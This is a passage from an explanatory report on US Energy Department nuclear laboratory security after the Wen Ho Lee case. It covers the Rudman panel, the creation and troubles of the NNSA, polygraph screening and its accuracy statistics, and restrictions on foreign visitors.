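Clinton had asked for an outside review on 18 March. Berger wrote in a memo to him that day that it was important to reassure Congress and the public. The attached talking points suggested a timetable of 60 days, but the work took 90. Warren Rudman's fellow panel members were Ann Caracristi, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had long advised the government on weapons; and Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs.

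The panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five weapons sites, including all three laboratories. Senior officials spoke on condition of anonymity, which probably made them franker but prevents outsiders from checking who said what. The report was the first the board had written for the public in its more than 35 years.

The panel published its findings in mid-June 1999. It praised Richardson's energy and agreed with many of his measures, but concluded that DOE was "incapable of reforming itself" in a lasting way, even under an active Secretary. The reforms of Watkins and Curtis had lapsed when they left, and the panel expected the next Secretary to care less about reform than Richardson, who had spent months under public attack.

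The panel's most telling evidence was that, even after the stand-down and the new announcements, an employee could still copy secret weapons information to a tape and walk out with it. Prosecutors later said Lee had removed files this way. DOE already had orders forbidding anyone to download classified files to removable media without specific authorisation, and Richardson had promised to enforce them. But the laboratories had not yet made the copying impossible for someone willing to break those orders. The panel noted that DOE had a budget of $18 billion and doubted that money was the obstacle.

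Officials told the panel of other lapses. A laboratory instructed to monitor outgoing email had checked the messages but not the attachments. In an area that foreign visitors often used, inspectors found an unsecured safe containing Restricted Data. Guards had not checked the safe since August 1998. A manager reportedly suggested that this was not a real lapse, because someone had to jiggle the lock to open the door.

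The panel also found a flaw in the security czar's position. He needed approval from a new Field Management Council before issuing policy. He did not sit on the council, and most of its members ran the programmes his rules would affect.

### A new agency, inside or outside DOE

The panel therefore wanted Congress to move the weapons laboratories into a new agency, and offered two designs. The first was a semi-autonomous Agency for Nuclear Stewardship within DOE, much as the National Security Agency sits within the Defense Department. Its director would report only to the Secretary of Energy. The second was a fully independent agency under the president, like NASA. The panel said either could work, but all its members opposed giving the laboratories to the Defense Department.

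Under both designs, the agency would have its own budget, staff and heads of security and counterintelligence, and would cut the laboratories' ties to DOE's field offices. Its director would serve at least five years, so that officials could not easily outlast a reformer. Only Congress could change its mission. Federal officials had considered moving the laboratories in 1976 and 1985, but left them where they were both times. This time Congress acted within months, creating the NNSA under a version of the semi-autonomous design.

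Many of the panel's other recommendations did not depend on a new agency. It wanted DOE to:

- withdraw clearances that people did not need, and suspend them more readily for cause;
- stop paying background investigators by the case, which rewarded speed over thoroughness;
- withhold fees from contractors that failed to meet security standards;
- send scientists to sensitive countries in pairs.

It also asked Congress to replace roughly 15 competing oversight committees with one joint committee.

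### Richardson's defence

Richardson rejected the panel's verdict and the idea of a separate agency. "We are making substantial progress," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Security Panel Assails Energy Dept*, and warned that a new agency would be "a fiefdom within a kingdom of fiefdoms". He preferred his security czar but said he might accept an under secretary for nuclear work who reported to him. In May he had assured Americans that their nuclear secrets were already safe, a claim the panel called overstated.

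Richardson had some evidence on his side. DOE had published a long list of completed steps, and the panel noted reports that the department had substantially met all the requirements of PDD-61. By October Curran had a staff of 130 and said that about three-quarters of his 46 recommendations were in place. Glenn Podonsky, the head of the independent oversight office, rated Los Alamos "satisfactory" after an August inspection, though he rated Livermore and Sandia only "marginal". He credited Richardson's involvement with getting an effective firewall installed at Los Alamos, where managers had resisted it as inconvenient. Curran and Podonsky both worked for Richardson, but Podonsky's office had a long record of criticising the laboratories.

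The claims about PDD-61 are weaker. Christopher Cox complained at the October hearing that DOE could count some recommendations as carried out as soon as Washington issued an order, whatever happened at the laboratories. Redmond's team confirmed this when it visited the laboratories. In May 1999, for example, DOE had listed as implemented a recommendation that counterintelligence officers contact every employee who dealt with people from sensitive countries. The officers knew about the recommendation but had not yet carried it out.

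Redmond's team thought Curran was an excellent choice and judged his annual inspections the most useful part of the programme. But in February 2000, two years after Clinton signed PDD-61, the team reported that DOE still needed to set contractual standards for rewarding or penalising the laboratories for their counterintelligence work.

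## What did creating the NNSA change?

In September 1999 Congress voted to put the weapons laboratories under a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work on 1 March 2000. The NNSA is part of DOE, but most DOE officials are not allowed to give it orders. Within a few years it had removed a layer of field offices and was planning its budgets better than DOE had. But NNSA and DOE headquarters staff with overlapping jobs argued for years over who was in charge. Inspectors also gave security lower ratings than before.

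### Four places to put the laboratories

Congress could have left the laboratories under DOE's existing managers, put them under a semi-autonomous agency inside the department, put them under a fully independent agency, or moved them to the Defense Department.

The alternative to creating the NNSA was to rely on Richardson's reforms. A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee, formed in October 1999 to oversee the reorganisation, credited him with making a start but thought the chain of command was still muddled. Its *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) cites Livermore as an example. Richardson had assigned each field office to a single headquarters programme, so Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, reported to the Office of Science.

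Congress was unlikely to move the weapons programme to the Defense Department. The Rudman panel had opposed the move, and Congress has historically been reluctant to give one department all the authority over nuclear weapons, as a Defense Science Board task force noted in 2006. A fully independent agency would have been the most clearly separate from DOE. Congress did not explain in the conference report on the law why it chose a semi-autonomous agency instead, but this design had the practical advantages of keeping a cabinet secretary in charge and keeping the laboratories available to DOE's civilian programmes, which relied on them for research.

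The NNSA's design received little public scrutiny. The House had voted only to give one assistant secretary direct authority over the laboratories, and the Senate bill had no similar provision. Negotiators from the two chambers then wrote the NNSA into the annual defence bill. John Spratt, who had served on the Cox Committee, complained that they had done this without committee hearings, floor debate or reasonable input from Democrats.

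### Who could give orders

The NNSA's head, the Administrator, is also an Under Secretary of Energy, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Under the 1999 Act, only the Energy Secretary could direct the Administrator, and the Secretary could delegate that power only to the Deputy Secretary. No other DOE official could direct employees of the NNSA or its contractors.

If an official in DOE's own security office found a weakness at Los Alamos, the official could discuss it with NNSA staff but could not order the laboratory to fix it. If they disagreed, the official had to take the matter to the Secretary, who could order the Administrator to act, and the Administrator would then instruct the laboratory. Congress hoped that this single chain of command would stop competing offices from giving the laboratories orders.

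The Secretary still had a great deal of power. He set policy for the NNSA, controlled its budget and could veto any policy the Administrator made. He could also send DOE officials to review its programmes, but they could only make recommendations.

The Act gave the NNSA a Chief of Defense Nuclear Security, responsible for physical and computer security, and a Chief of Defense Nuclear Counterintelligence. The Secretary appointed both, and the Administrator suggested candidates. They reported to the Administrator but could go directly to the Secretary. DOE also kept its own Office of Counterintelligence, which set counterintelligence policy for every DOE site, including the laboratories, where the NNSA's counterintelligence office carried it out.

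Some provisions addressed specific failures of the 1990s. Anyone who used an NNSA computer had to agree in writing that investigators could search it, and the consent lasted for three years after the person's access ended. Investigators in the Lee case had overlooked a similar waiver. Each laboratory director had to certify every year whether the laboratory met all of DOE's security requirements. The NNSA also had to give Congress a five-year spending plan; an earlier law had required one from DOE, without result.

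Congress left out one of the Rudman panel's main protections, a minimum five-year term for the agency's head.

### Two jobs for the same officials

President Clinton disliked the new structure but was unwilling to veto the whole defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves DOE Reorganization; Clinton Leaves Control With Energy Secretary*. He signed it on 5 October 1999, declaring "serious reservations" about parts of it in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1999). His main objection, quoted in the Federalist Society's *Clinton to Nullify Provisions of National Security Law* (1999), was that the Act tried to isolate NNSA staff and contractors from outside direction. Clinton told Richardson to act as Administrator until further notice and to give DOE officials posts in the NNSA while they kept their existing jobs, a practice known in Washington as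 dual-hatting.

Richardson met the leaders of the House panel, Republican Mac Thornberry and Democrat Ellen Tauscher, on 22 October. He gave them a draft amendment that would let him delegate authority over the NNSA to DOE staff, and strongly implied that he would testify only if they supported it. In January 2000 he sent Congress the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000), which paired the jobs as follows:

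| DOE official | Second post, in the NNSA |
|---|---|
| Director of Counterintelligence | Chief of Defense Nuclear Counterintelligence |
| Director of Security and Emergency Operations | Chief of Defense Nuclear Security |
| General Counsel and deputy | General Counsel and deputy |
| Assistant Secretary for Environment, Safety and Health | Official with power to shut down unsafe facilities |
| Managers of the Oakland, Oak Ridge and Savannah River field offices | Field managers for NNSA operations |

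Curran and Habiger, who already ran counterintelligence and security for the Department of Energy, would also have done so for the agency that Congress had tried to separate from it. The department argued that sharing officials would keep policy consistent, that it had little time before March, and that the next administration could reconsider the arrangement within a year. It also repeated Richardson's complaint that he would have to answer for the NNSA without the authority to change it.

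This complaint exaggerated the law's effect, because the Secretary could order the Administrator to do almost anything. Richardson's point about delegation was stronger, because a Secretary cannot personally follow every dispute in a weapons programme and the Act allowed only one other person to do it for him.

The House panel replied in February that dual-hatting was illegal, relying on a Congressional Research Service analysis that called such appointments "plainly contrary to the letter and intent of the law". Spratt refused to sign. He did not think the analysis settled the question, and he thought the Act itself needed another look. He found it odd to try to correct an organisation that was set on doing things its own way by giving it more autonomy, and he recalled that the Atomic Energy Commission, a truly autonomous agency, had left pollution that the government was still paying to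 clean up. He also predicted that the NNSA would have to either duplicate DOE's lawyers and other support staff or share them.

Under criticism, Richardson gave way during 2000 and appointed separate people. Congress then amended the Act to forbid dual-hatting.

### Two counterintelligence offices

With the posts separated, DOE and the NNSA each had a counterintelligence chief, but they shared the headquarters staff who did the analysis, investigations and training. The Secretary set up this arrangement in a January 2001 memorandum, which left the money in DOE's budget. DOE managers also wrote the shared staff's performance ratings. NNSA officials told GAO for its 2007 report, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, that they therefore had less influence over what the staff worked on. DOE officials thought the two sides had equal influence.

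The offices also disagreed about what counterintelligence was for. The NNSA wanted to concentrate on preventing espionage, while DOE's office mainly investigated past incidents. In August 2005 the NNSA's chief asked DOE to consider moving resources to the places where a loss would do the most harm, which generally meant the weapons sites. She had received no answer by November 2006.

Even a routine policy could take more than a year to settle. In September 2004, the NNSA began seeking DOE's agreement to joint rules on reviewing personnel security files and sharing counterintelligence information. After almost a year without a reply, it issued its own rules. DOE demanded that the NNSA withdraw them, then adopted them itself in April 2006.

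The confusion also affected employees. In mid-2005 an intruder broke into an unclassified NNSA computer and stole the names and Social Security numbers of 1,502 people who worked for the agency. Nobody told them until June 2006, after the theft came up at a congressional hearing. DOE's inspector general found several reasons for the slow response and recommended that the department clarify the roles of its counterintelligence officials.

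Congress reluctantly merged the DOE and NNSA counterintelligence programmes under DOE in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2007. The conferees thought that better management could have solved many of the problems, and they doubted that DOE had ever faithfully carried out the structure in the 1999 Act. They also noted that DOE had just recombined its intelligence and counterintelligence offices, which would return the whole function to the form it had when the espionage problems occurred. Congress therefore made the merger temporary, and the NNSA was due to get its staff and money back after 30 September 2010.

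### What GAO found in 2007

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, spent almost two years reviewing the NNSA. To judge security, it compared the sites' ratings from the five years before the NNSA started work with those from the five years after. Some ratings came from the NNSA's site offices, the small federal teams that oversee the contractor at each laboratory or plant. Others came from DOE's Office of Independent Oversight, whose inspectors visited about every 18 months. Both offices rated subjects such as guards, document control and computer security as satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory, or in equivalent terms.

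| Share of ratings that were satisfactory | Fiscal 1996–2000 | Fiscal 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All security, site offices | 86% | 81% |
| All security, independent inspectors | 82% | 52% |
| Physical security, site offices | 84% | 82% |
| Physical security, independent inspectors | 80% | 49% |
| Computer security, site offices | 92% | 77% |
| Computer security, independent inspectors | 86% | 60% |

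The independent inspectors' physical security ratings were marginal or unsatisfactory more than half the time at three sites: Sandia in New Mexico, the Nevada Test Site, and Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee. Their worst computer security ratings went to Los Alamos, Sandia, Y-12, and Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas.

The government tightened its physical security requirements after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so a site could improve and still receive a lower rating. These figures therefore do not show that the NNSA made the laboratories less safe. The decline in the computer ratings is harder to dismiss because both sets of assessors recorded it, although the inspectors' percentages come from only 14 ratings in the first period and 15 in the second. NNSA officials told GAO that they believed security had improved, but they had no good measurements to prove it.

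The Office of Independent Oversight reported in 2005 that site office surveys missed significant faults that its own inspectors found, and that the site offices often tested too little and sometimes did not explain their ratings. This is worrying because the site offices were the NNSA's main day-to-day check on its contractors.

Most of the site offices were also short of staff. In fiscal 2005 the Los Alamos office needed 18 federal security staff and had 9, up from 4 in 2002. The Nevada office needed 21 and had 14. Three offices, all at weapons laboratories, could not find records of how many people they had needed in most of the years GAO asked about. The NNSA had cut its federal workforce by about 17% by the end of fiscal 2004 without first working out which skills it needed. The Los Alamos office received no training money for fiscal 2006.

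Headquarters gave the site offices little help for several years. Four people served as security chief in less than seven years, often in an acting capacity. From 2003 one chief also ran the NNSA's facilities and operations, another case of dual-hatting, this time within the agency. The Administrator who had arranged this later said he regretted it because it made the security post less visible. The third chief kept only a small staff and left nearly all headquarters oversight to DOE's inspectors, who visited periodically and weren't responsible for daily supervision. GAO had a higher opinion of the chief in office in 2007, who had set up his own oversight office and held monthly calls with the sites. The NNSA had also recently replaced the federal security directors at Los Alamos, Nevada and Y-12.

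### A layer removed and a layer added

The best argument for the NNSA starts with its field offices. In December 2002 it abolished its operations offices in New Mexico, Nevada and California, including the large Albuquerque office that the Rudman panel had criticised, and strengthened the site offices. GAO found in 2004 that the change had clarified lines of authority and improved communication. The NNSA also introduced a planning and budgeting system modelled on the Defense Department's. In 2007, GAO judged that the agency had made significant progress with the system and was a success in some areas.

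The planning still had gaps. The NNSA reviewed in detail the cost estimates for only about 12% of its budget, although DOE required at least 20% a year. In fiscal 2006 it fully met about 52% of its programme goals, compared with 79% for the rest of DOE. In May 2006 it put the site office managers, whose staff checked contractors' security, under the deputy administrator who ran weapons work. Watkins had taken the security office out of DOE's weapons programme in 1990 to avoid much the same conflict of interest.

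At headquarters, much of what Spratt had predicted came true. DOE and the NNSA each had offices for law, budgets, public affairs, computers and security, and in most of these areas they had never agreed who did what. NNSA staff had to follow two budget processes. Two chief information officers separately asked contractors for the same kinds of data. The NNSA required Sandia to erase discarded electronic storage media magnetically, while DOE required it to destroy them physically. Sandia obtained an exemption from DOE's rule, but inspectors found that nobody had fully assessed the risk, and Sandia went back to destroying the media.

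The NNSA handled about 40% of DOE's budget and programmes, but it had 35 lawyers to the rest of the department's 277, and 50 information technology staff to DOE's 522. It relied on DOE's lawyers for a significant part of its legal work. The NNSA's first Administrator told GAO that DOE could control his agency's agenda by deciding which issues to review and when. An internal study in 2005 criticised DOE staff for "second-guessing" the NNSA.

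Supporters of the reform blamed DOE for this. An official of the Defense Science Board task force told GAO that the department had settled the NNSA's fate when it decided, in the January 2000 plan, not to transfer certain functions. There is good evidence that DOE resisted, including by blocking the NNSA's own purchasing rules from 2004. But the idea of a "separately organised" agency was vague from the start. The Rudman panel had named the Pentagon's research agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration as possible models, but officials at both told GAO that they did not consider their agency separately organised or think its methods would suit the NNSA. A former senior official admitted that he had never known what the phrase meant.

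### Later reviews and the agency's position today

In January 2006, the Defense Science Board task force proposed moving the weapons programme from DOE to an independent agency overseen by a board of cabinet secretaries. The NNSA's first two Administrators generally opposed removing it from DOE. The second said that the two were too entangled for separation to be worthwhile. GAO also thought such a drastic change unnecessary, and instead asked DOE to define the NNSA's status clearly and write procedures for settling disputes.

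DOE rejected both recommendations. The Deputy Secretary replied that the Act ruled out such procedures because only he and the Secretary, "acting personally", could resolve a disagreement with the NNSA. GAO later accepted that DOE and the NNSA were resolving disputes in practice, but it recorded that DOE never carried out the request to define the NNSA's status.

The agency asserted its independence aggressively until July 2012, when a security breach at Y-12 embarrassed it, and it has been less independent since. In 2014 a panel appointed under an act of Congress concluded that semi-autonomy had failed. Its leaders were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had directed a review of the NNSA's security in 2005. The panel wanted to put the programme firmly back under the Energy Secretary, the opposite of what the Defense Science Board task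 force had proposed. Congress adopted neither plan. Several more studies of the agency's governance followed, including some by the National Academies. In May 2019 GAO found that the NNSA's standing still depended largely on how well the Secretary and the Administrator worked together.

The NNSA remains a separately organised agency within DOE. Congress has amended the 1999 Act rather than replacing it. DOE's *National Nuclear Security Administration Act* (2024) lists seven laws that had amended it by the end of 2006. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 includes a provision about an internal council that advises the agency. According to the copy of the US Code on the website CustomsMobile, checked in May 2026, this provision does not change the Energy Secretary's authority over the NNSA's management, planning and oversight.

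## Did polygraph tests and limits on foreign scientists protect secrets?

In 1999 DOE began polygraph screening of employees with access to its most sensitive secrets, and Congress required background checks on visitors from sensitive countries. Polygraph tests were a poor way to find spies, although they may have deterred some people and prompted others to confess. DOE cut them back sharply in 2006. The checks on visitors addressed a real weakness, because people with links to foreign intelligence had been entering the laboratories without DOE's knowledge. But there was little public evidence that weapons secrets had been lost through visitors.

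### How polygraph screening grew

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks yes-or-no questions. The examiner suspects deception when a person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions than to comparison questions. When investigating a specific event, such as a missing file, the examiner can ask precise questions. In screening, the examiner tests people who are not suspected of anything specific, so the questions have to be general, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information.

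A 1988 law stops most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but it exempts contractors doing DOE's nuclear weapons work. DOE had nevertheless used polygraphs only to investigate specific events. PDD-61 then suggested screening as one possible reform, and DOE introduced it on 17 March 1999, nine days after Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee. The tests covered espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts and deliberate damage to government information systems.

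The number of people subject to screening changed repeatedly over the next seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*:

| Date | Decision | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | DOE begins screening | About 800 |
| August 1999 | DOE proposes adding contractor employees with access to its most sensitive secrets | 3,000 |
| Autumn 1999 | Congress requires screening in certain high-risk programmes | 13,000 |
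| December 1999 | Richardson says a smaller programme would be enough | 800 |
| April 2003 | Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposes keeping the existing rules | Potentially more than 20,000 |
| September 2003 | His deputy, Kyle McSlarrow, recommends cutting the programme | About 4,500 |
| October 2006 | A new rule ends routine screening | 2,000 to 2,500 in 2006–07 |

Until autumn 1999, the Energy Secretary could decide whether to polygraph anyone. Congress then took that choice away. Richardson announced in December that 800 tests would be enough, but this had no legal force unless Congress changed the law. In October 2000, Congress instead expanded the requirement to include everyone at DOE with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of tightly restricted intelligence.

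### What the scientists objected to

DOE held hearings at all three weapons laboratories and in Washington in September 1999. It heard 87 speakers and received 105 written comments, which it answered that December in its *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999). Many critics argued that polygraph screening had no scientific basis and would label honest people as liars while failing to detect some who lied. Some warned that illness or drugs such as beta blockers could distort the results. At least ten objected that DOE was asking them to prove their loyalty, and several cited military service or years of weapons work as sufficient proof.

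DOE replied that a drug or illness would affect a person's reactions to every question, whereas the examiner looks for differences between questions. It still added an exemption for people whose medical condition or treatment ruled out a test. DOE also said it was no longer free to agree with critics who doubted that screening worked, because Congress had made a polygraph programme compulsory during the public comment period. That was a fair answer for the programmes Congress had named, but the rule also covered other groups, and DOE could have listened to the critics about those.

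Many commenters warned that the tests would drive scientists away, and that losing them would eventually harm national security more than the tests could protect it. DOE answered that the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all used polygraphs and still recruited excellent scientists. The comparison is partly fair, but people who apply to an intelligence agency expect a polygraph. DOE was imposing one on scientists who had taken their jobs without it and could often find work at a university or technology company.

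### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In November 2000 DOE hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence, and a year later Congress ordered DOE to take the results into account in a new polygraph programme. A committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, released its report in October 2002, and it was published as *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The report examined 57 studies of polygraph accuracy, all of which tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Examiners in those studies told lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. The committee considered the studies generally weak and thought that accuracy in real screening was almost certainly lower. It found only one field study of pre-employment screening, which was flawed.

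The committee then worked through an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy score of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. That was higher than the research supported for screening. An examiner still has to choose a threshold for how suspicious a reaction must be before the person fails. A stricter threshold catches more spies but also fails more innocent people. The first four rows of the table are the committee's, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

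| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 8 ÷ 1,606 = 0.5% | 2 ÷ 41 = 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 2 ÷ 8,394 = 0.02% | 8 ÷ 9,959 = 0.08% |

At the strict threshold, the test wrongly fails about 16% of innocent employees. Because innocent employees outnumber spies by 999 to 1, about 200 of them fail for every spy the test catches. At the lenient threshold, a failure is stronger evidence of spying, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Passing at that threshold is also very weak evidence of innocence, since it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

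A failed test is weaker evidence of spying when spies are rarer. If the 10,000 included one spy instead of ten, and the error rates stayed the same, the chance that someone who failed the strict test was a spy would drop to about 1 in 2,000. Nobody knows how many spies the weapons laboratories employed, but the committee assumed the proportion was extremely low.

Investigators would have to look into all 1,606 people who failed, because there is no more accurate test to follow the polygraph. Doctors who screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests usually have one. The committee also worried about countermeasures, the physical or mental tricks people use to alter their reactions. A trained foreign agent is more likely to know these than an ordinary employee, so the test may work worst on the people it is meant to catch. Even without countermeasures, examiners can disagree about a result,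 as they did over Wen Ho Lee's test in December 1998.

The committee concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on. It said that if DOE used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never be the sole basis for punishment.

### The case for testing anyway

Some defenders of the polygraph disputed the accuracy figures. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, pointed to 80 research projects since 1980 that it said showed accuracy of 80 to 98%. Most of those projects also concerned specific events. Even if a test correctly classified 98% of both spies and innocent people, about 200 of the 9,990 innocent employees would fail, and only about 1 in 21 of those who failed would be a spy.

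A better defence is that a polygraph can be useful without being accurate. Someone tempted to sell secrets may decide against it if they expect to be tested, and someone with something to hide may admit it during the test. In 1983 a congressional research office found that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about these admissions than about the charts. In 2000 Paul Redmond's panel called the polygraph an "essential element" of the programme despite its uncertain results.

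The National Research Council committee agreed that screening probably deterred some violations, led to more admissions of wrongdoing and discouraged some unsuitable applicants, though it based this on field reports and indirect evidence. It also noted that these benefits depend on people believing the test works. This was a particular problem at the weapons laboratories, where Redmond's panel found staff attitudes to the polygraph "very negative". A physicist who has read the studies has less reason to fear the test, although even a sceptical spy cannot be sure of passing.

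Managers who treat a passed polygraph test as proof of loyalty may pay less attention to security violations or take less care when they repeat background investigations. Jeff Bingaman, a Democratic senator from New Mexico, gave this risk as a reason to oppose DOE's polygraph programme.

### The 2006 rule

DOE initially kept the programme much as it was. In April 2003 Abraham proposed to retain it, citing the war in Iraq and the fight against terrorism. He argued that DOE already used test results only to prompt further investigation, as the committee had advised. Bingaman and New Mexico's Republican senator, Pete Domenici, objected. By September McSlarrow was recommending a much smaller programme. DOE proposed one in January 2005, but it would still have required tests for people with regular access to the department's top secret information. Only one of the ten parties that commented supported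 relying on the polygraph.

The final rule, set out in the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), took effect on 30 October 2006, four years after the committee's report. It replaced routine polygraph tests with a counterintelligence evaluation, in which officials review a person's security file and other information DOE holds. People in certain high-risk jobs have one before they start and again every five years. DOE requires a polygraph test only if:

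- the evaluation raises concerns about foreign connections;
- the person will work at DOE on another agency's activities, and that agency demands a test;
- the person is moving to another agency that asks for one;
- DOE selects the person at random;
- DOE is investigating a specific incident.

DOE hoped random tests would keep the deterrent with far fewer examinations. The committee had suggested that unpredictable tests probably deter people more than tests at fixed intervals. DOE's 2005 proposal would have put about 6,000 people in the random pool and tested a small percentage of them each year. The 2006 rule also kept an existing ban on punishing people or denying them access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result.

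DOE rejected calls to abandon the polygraph, saying Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph programme. The regulation was still in the federal code in August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition.

### More visitors, few checks

The second control applied to outsiders and temporary workers. In 1986 and 1987 the three weapons laboratories received about 3,800 foreign visitors a year. By the mid-1990s the number was about 5,900, and in 1998 it reached 7,600, of whom about 34% came from sensitive countries, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The National Academies gave a figure of 6,398 for 1998, but this is exactly GAO's annual average for 1994 to 1996, so it is probably misdated.

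Visits from sensitive countries grew fastest. Keith Fultz (1998), in *Problems in DOE's Foreign Visitor Program Persist*, his testimony to Congress for GAO, reported that the yearly average rose from 513 in the late 1980s to 1,824 in the mid-1990s. Visitors from China rose from 67 a year to 488, and those from the Soviet Union and its successor states rose from 33 to 839 as the end of the Cold War allowed new cooperation.

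Before a visit, DOE could request an indices check, which asked the FBI and the CIA whether they held any information linking the visitor to crime or espionage. GAO found in 1988 that DOE had obtained the required information in advance for fewer than 10% of visitors from communist and other sensitive countries. DOE promised to improve and rewrote its rules, but in 1994 it excused Los Alamos and Sandia from most of the checks because of costs and backlogs. The two laboratories then obtained checks on only 5% of their visitors from sensitive countries. When GAO compared some of the unchecked names with FBI data, it found people with connections to foreign intelligence organisations.

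The laboratories also struggled to control what visitors learned. They were supposed to ask for DOE's approval for visits involving sensitive subjects, but DOE had never clearly defined which subjects were sensitive. One laboratory did not ask DOE before taking on an Indian citizen from a defence-related facility in India for a long project on beryllium compounds, although nuclear weapons contain beryllium metal. Another left six boxes of papers marked "sensitive material" in a hallway that foreign visitors could use. Some visitors could enter buildings after hours without an escort.

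Fultz told Congress that DOE had agreed with GAO's recommendations in 1988 but never fully carried them out. He also advised against DOE's plan to let laboratory directors approve visits from sensitive countries themselves, because earlier transfers of responsibility to the laboratories had gone badly.

### The restrictions of 1999

DOE issued new rules on foreign visits in July 1999. According to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories*, DOE sent the laboratories a list of sensitive subjects that month and committed to reviewing the list at least every six months.

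Congress went further in October. The law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, required an indices check before any citizen of a sensitive country could enter the non-public areas of a weapons laboratory. Starting on 4 November 1999, it also barred these visitors completely. The ban at each laboratory would last until 3 January 2000 or until 45 days after the heads of the FBI, the CIA and DOE counterintelligence had all certified that its visitor programme was safe, whichever was later.

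The ban had large exceptions. It did not apply to foreign scientists already working at the laboratories who had been through a check, or to programmes for reducing and securing the former Soviet nuclear arsenal. Almost half of all visitors from sensitive countries in the mid-1990s came from former Soviet states, so the second exception may have covered many people. The Secretary could also admit individuals or delegations in the interest of national security, but had to report each waiver to Congress the following month.

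Congress wanted the FBI and CIA to finish each check within 15 days. A check that quick can find only what the agencies already know, so it would miss a scientist whom a foreign service had recruited secretly or approached only after the visit.

### The cost to science and recruitment

A committee of scientists and other experts examined the restrictions in the National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999). DOE's laboratories did only 1 to 2% of the world's research and development, so they depended on work done elsewhere. About 70 to 75% of the weapons laboratories' own work was unclassified. Even weapons designers needed to follow advances in materials, lasers and computing. The committee warned that if the United States closed its laboratories to Russian experts, Russia would probably bar the Americans who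 were helping to secure weapons-grade material at Russian sites.

The committee judged the existing procedures "generally adequate" because it knew of no study of recent espionage that had traced the loss of classified information to exchanges with foreign scientists. That judgment was too strong, since the committee had not seen the classified assessments and GAO had found several cases in which laboratory staff improperly released sensitive or classified information to foreign nationals. The committee's narrower warning that focusing on foreigners could distract from the real source of a leak was sounder. Peter Lee, the one scientist to admit giving laboratory secrets to China, was an American employee who did it on trips abroad.

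The effect of these controls on recruitment is harder to establish. The National Academies committee thought leading researchers would avoid a life spent "behind the fence", and in 2003 managers at the weapons laboratories told DOE they worried about the polygraph's effect on morale and hiring. But these were predictions, and the controls cannot explain all the laboratories' later trouble in hiring or keeping staff. In March 1999, the month polygraph screening began, a commission had already described DOE as being in a war for talent with private companies.

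Asian American scientists had a further reason to stay away from the laboratories. The Congressional Research Service noted that the main suspects in the three best-known Chinese espionage cases were all scientists born in Taiwan. After Wen Ho Lee's arrest, Asian American employees complained of ethnic profiling, and in 2000 some Asian American academic groups urged scientists to boycott jobs at the laboratories. The polygraph may have added to the unfairness, because the National Research Council committee found evidence that truthful people can react to the test much as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

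Concerns about discrimination also persist in research security beyond the weapons laboratories. GAO's *Agencies Should Assess Safeguards Against Discrimination* (2026) examined the rules federal agencies use to keep improper foreign influence out of the research they fund, and called on agencies to check their protections against bias by race, ethnicity or national origin.

### Uneven enforcement

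The laboratories did not always follow the new visitor rules. After the Lee case, DOE barred foreign nationals from working on secret research programmes, but in January 2004 its inspector general found them doing so at Los Alamos, Sandia and Oak Ridge, according to *Labs Sloppy Security for Classified Tech* (2004). A few years later, the inspector general told Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman that some DOE sites had failed to verify visitors' passports and visas. Others had let visitors use sensitive information systems before a counterintelligence review, or had not cancelled their badges when they finished their research, Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily.

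Jay Tilden, speaking for DOE, told the House Science Committee that all foreign nationals now undergo indices checks, the basic form of screening, and that those from sensitive countries may face further counterintelligence scrutiny. Only 5% were checked in the 1990s, though the claim that everyone is now checked is DOE's own description of its practice.

DOE has had more trouble monitoring people who already have access. In 2023 GAO criticised it for not fully implementing its insider threat programme, according to ClearanceJobs' *National Laboratories the Weakest Link in Government Secrecy* (2023). Since 2020 DOE has barred its employees and those of its laboratories from joining talent recruitment programmes sponsored by foreign governments. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found that the department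 had not consistently applied the order containing this ban.

### The ban on citizens of four countries

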